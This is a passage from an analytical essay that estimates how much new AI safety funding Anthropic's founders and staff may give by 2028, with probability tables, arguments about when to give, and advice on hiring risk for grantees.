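The $112bn is the best-supported input. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), each of the seven founders still holds about 237 million shares after selling some in the offering. At $83 a share, their combined holdings and the cash from the sale total about $140bn, and 80% of that is $112bn.

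Follow-through is much harder to estimate. The 0.36 is the share of deceased Giving Pledge signers who kept their promise (8 of 22), used here as a stand-in for a share of money. Two advisers to technology donors, writing in Fortune (2026), also call follow-through on that pledge "underwhelming". But they sell advice on giving, so they have a reason to say donors need help.

In the pessimistic case, total funding rises to $1.93bn, but it would have to exceed $1.96bn to beat inflation. Funding is therefore flat even though no existing funder cuts its giving. The dollar total would fall only if existing funders cut their giving by more than new donors add.

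In the middle case, funding is flat only if existing funders cut their giving by at least a fifth, or about $370m. In the optimistic case, funding grows even if they all stop giving.

These figures leave out Anthropic's staff. Their pledges and the company's match were worth about $66bn at the offer price, and at least some of the pledges are legally binding. With follow-through of 0.9 and the other inputs unchanged, staff would add $0.12bn a year in the pessimistic case, $0.71bn in the middle case and $4.0bn in the optimistic case. This would bring the pessimistic case to $2.05bn, which is slight growth. An estimate that covers only the founders therefore overstates the chance of flat funding.

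### Why multiplying cautious guesses gives too low an answer

People often lower each guess a little to be safe. If an analyst lowers four fractions by a quarter each and then multiplies them, the result is 32% of the analyst's best guess. With eight fractions, it is 10%. Each guess still looks reasonable, so the bias is easy to miss.

The middle case has some of this bias. It assumes the shares keep 0.6 of their offer price, or about $50 each, which is 56% below the 4 December price. That could easily happen, but it is a cautious guess for the middle of the range.

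Long chains of guesses can also make likely events look unlikely. In December 2025 a forum commenter argued that it was too early to prepare for a large inflow of Anthropic money. The commenter gave three steps a chance of about 50% each and arrived at roughly 10%, while admitting that the numbers were arbitrary. The first step was that Anthropic would list its shares within two years. It did so within one, which by itself doubled the estimate.

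The steps also depend on each other, so good outcomes tend to occur together, as do bad ones. A founder who moves shares into a fund as soon as the lock-up ends probably cares about giving quickly, and is more likely than average to make grants quickly. A founder whose shares have crashed may delay giving in the hope that the price recovers, and then pay out less to preserve what is left.

The next table shows how much this matters for the founders' money. Each input starts at its middle value. The shares have a one-in-ten chance of being worth less than a third of that value and the same chance of being worth more than three times it. The other three inputs each have a one-in-ten chance of being less than half their middle value and a one-in-ten chance of being more than double it. The calculation assumes the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve.

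| How the inputs move | One-in-ten low | Middle | One-in-ten high | Chance of less than $110m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | $0.10bn | $0.48bn | $2.5bn | 12% |
| Partly together (correlation of 0.5) | $0.04bn | $0.48bn | $6.0bn | 23% |
| Exactly together | $0.02bn | $0.48bn | $12bn | 28% |

The middle estimate is the same in every row, but when the inputs are partly correlated, the chance that funding fails to outpace inflation roughly doubles, and the chance of a very large increase also rises.

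The average is also much higher than the middle estimate, because a few very good outcomes pull it up. Even if the inputs are independent, the average is about $1.1bn a year. A funder deciding how many grantmakers to train should consider those good outcomes, but an organisation with salaries to pay should give more weight to the bad ones.

### The chance of flat funding

If staff donations have the same spread as the founders', and the inputs are partly correlated, new donors give about $1.2bn a year in the middle case. The chance of flat funding then depends on what existing funders do. The OpenAI Foundation counts as an existing funder because the 2026 total already includes its grants. The chances in the fourth column are guesses.

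| New money in 2028 | Chance | What existing funders must do for funding to be flat | Chance that they do | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $0.11bn | 11% | Cut, hold steady or grow too little | 70% | 7.7% |
| $0.11bn to $0.5bn | 22% | Cut by up to $0.39bn | 35% | 7.7% |
| Over $0.5bn | 67% | Cut by more than $0.39bn | 10% | 6.7% |
| Sum | 100% | | | 22% |

The 70% is high because a crash in AI shares would probably hurt new and existing donors at the same time. The 35% allows for the unusually large number of multi-year grants that Coefficient Giving approved in 2026, which could cause its new commitments to fall in 2028 even if AI safety remained as high a priority as it is now. Raising the three guesses to 90%, 60% and 25% gives a 40% chance of flat funding, while halving the original guesses gives 11%.

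The result could also depend on how funding is counted. Manifund's estimate of Longview's 2026 funding fell by $150m between July and November, which is more than the $110m that separates flat funding from growth. If the real change by 2028 is small, two careful analysts could disagree about whether funding grew.

### Giving before the new money arrives

In December 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly worth about $300bn, Jeff Kaufman argued for donating early. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, he imagines a charity that will get $1m from other donors this year and $10m next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all this year or half each year. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's budget by about 9% this year but only 1% next year, so Kaufman would give it this year.

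Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He also said his argument could fail if Anthropic collapsed, or if its employees had to wait a long time to sell their shares or wanted to fund different things.

If the money never comes, how much a donor loses depends on what other donors do instead. The table compares giving everything now with splitting the donation across years, assuming that each doubling of the charity's yearly budget does the same amount of good. Other donors give $1m this year in every row.

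| Other donors' gifts next year | Better choice | Advantage, as a share of the good done by one doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10m | All now | 11% |
| $2m | All now | 5.5% |
| $1m | Split | 1.2% |
| $0.5m | Split | 14% |

If other donors will give either $10m or $1m next year, giving everything now is better as long as the chance of $10m is above about one in ten. But if other donors halve their gifts, a donor who gave early loses more than they would have gained from the $10m. Early donors should therefore worry less about flat funding than about a sharp fall in funding for the charity they support.

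Kaufman was right about timing, though not mainly because of Anthropic's staff. Funding more than doubled in 2026, and the largest part of the increase came from Coefficient. A gift made in December 2025 was therefore a larger share of the field's money than the same gift would be today.

The argument for giving early is weaker now. A large funder that expects new donors can move its own grants forward until an extra dollar does about as much good this year as next. Coefficient is already spending faster partly for this reason, so a small donor gains less by giving early.

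The case for early funding is still strong for new groups that large funders haven't noticed. Timaeus, now part of Resolution, was one such group when Manifund's regrantors funded it in 2023. Most small grants won't turn out that well, but a new group needs early money before it can use a large grant.

### What each mistake costs

A small donor who gives early, expecting a boom that doesn't happen, has less money left for later. This mistake does fairly little harm unless other funders cut back sharply, as long as the donor keeps enough savings to live on. A small donor can also choose groups that the new money is unlikely to reach, such as those campaigning for a pause in AI development. Political groups are another option, because staff can't use their matched shares for campaigns. All these groups will probably need the money whether or not the boom happens.

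Large funders' own decisions affect the total. Coefficient can prevent flat funding by itself if it raises its AI grants by 11%, or about $110m, and other funders hold steady. If it spends heavily now and the new donors don't come, it will have less money to support its grantees when they have no other source of funding. But if it holds back and the donors do come, too few organisations may be ready to use the new money.

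Preparing to make more grants costs little compared with the money at stake. Suppose ten extra grantmakers cost $4m a year and could each handle $10m to $30m of grants. Without them, $100m to $300m might be granted a year late. If that delay wastes a tenth of the money's value, the loss is $10m to $30m. Hiring them is then worthwhile if the chance that the money arrives is above 40% for $100m, or above 13% for $300m.

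Dickens objected that Reinstein's page recommended hiring more grantmakers to prepare for the sceptical case, when they are mainly useful if that case is wrong. That is true, but a funder who thinks the sceptical case is fairly likely can still have good reason to hire them, because having too few if funding grows could do much more harm than having too many if it doesn't.

An organisation that is hiring faces the greatest risk. Suppose it has 20 staff, each costing $250,000 a year, and $7.5m in the bank at the start of 2027. It could hire ten more people now, hire five, or wait.

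| Staff | Yearly cost | When the money runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $5m | End of June 2028 |
| 25 | $6.25m | Mid-March 2028 |
| 30 | $7.5m | End of December 2027 |

If an Anthropic employee takes until August 2027 to choose where to give and the funder takes three months to approve the grant, the organisation will get its answer in November. With 30 staff, it would then have enough money for about one more month. If the answer is no, it will have to lay people off, and some of the best staff may leave before that.

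If the organisation waits to hire and the money does come, it loses about a year of work from ten people. That loss is significant, especially for an organisation that expects the most important decisions about AI to come within two years. Such an organisation might reasonably take more risk than one planning for a decade. Many groups could sensibly compromise by hiring five people now and the other five after a grant is signed.

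Dickens believes that almost no organisations are counting on the new money, because nonprofits usually plan around the cash they have and what they expect to raise within a year. BlueDot's plan to grow from 20 to about 50 people seems to fit this. BlueDot has raised $71m in total, according to Manifund, including $25.6m over three years from Coefficient, so it may not need Anthropic's donors to pay for that growth.

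But some people are urging founders to plan around the boom. *Find Funding Fast*, which promotes a programme for software startups in San Francisco, says now is an excellent time to start a company because of "vast torrents of funding" from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation. The idea is that charities will pay companies for services or invest in them. If the money came late, such a company would be in an even weaker position than a charity, because its customers would have to raise money before they could spend it.

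Even a public announcement doesn't guarantee payment. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its recommendations on 30 September 2026 and withdrew one three days later because of the recipient's public statements. The recipient had already received a smaller advance grant but won't get the rest. An organisation should therefore base permanent jobs on money it has received or instalments a funder is legally bound to pay.

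### Signs to watch

Much of the useful evidence will arrive during 2027, well before anyone can add up the grants made in 2028. Some of these dates are approximate because they depend on when organisations publish their results.

| Date | Event | What would suggest growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | Transformative AI Fund's first quarterly report is due | It has started making grants at a steady pace |
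| Early 2027 | Coefficient may announce its plans for the year | An AI budget of at least $1bn |
| Early 2027 | Anthropic publishes its 2026 results and staff can sell more shares | Staff start moving money to charities |
| March 2027 | The OpenAI Foundation's first year of promised spending ends | A published list with more than $250m for AI safety |
| Mid-May 2027 | Staff can sell most of their shares and founders can sell some | A share price above $83 |
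| 18 November 2027 | The founders' lock-up ends at the latest | Founders name recipients or hire grantmakers |

The share price in May is probably the most important of these. If it equals the offer price, the middle estimate for the founders rises from $0.48bn to $0.81bn a year. If it is $25, the estimate falls to $0.24bn. The price could still change a lot before donors sell, especially for founders who wait until November.

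The founders can start giving before November. Novaknown reports that they can sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the listing. At the offer price, the seven founders' sales would total about $40bn. Giving $110m to AI safety would take less than 0.3% of that, so the lock-up will be a poor explanation if they still give nothing after May.

Outsiders may learn about some gifts quickly. Dario and Daniela Amodei have to report gifts of shares to the US Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days. A report would show that shares had moved, but the recipient could be a donor-advised fund that pays nothing out for years. Founders who aren't directors or senior officers may not have to report at all.

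Coefficient's 2027 budget is a better guide to existing funding than its incomplete public grant list. Some of its 2026 grants already cover 2027 and 2028, so the budget could fall below $1bn without Coefficient having lost interest. A cut to renewals for organisations whose grants were ending would be more worrying.

The OpenAI Foundation's list of grants, if it publishes one, will show whether the $250m estimate for 2026 is right. A much lower figure would be bad news about the foundation, but it would also reduce the 2026 total and so make later growth look easier to achieve. Payments matter as well as approvals, because the foundation's payments have lagged well behind the grants it has approved.

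Tax returns will provide the most reliable evidence, but they come late. US foundations have four and a half months after their financial year ends to file, and can get a six-month extension. The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2026 may therefore not appear until November 2027, and returns covering all of 2028 not until November 2029. Even these returns will give incomplete evidence about donor-advised funds, because the organisations that run the funds report combined totals and don't have to show what each donor's account has paid out.
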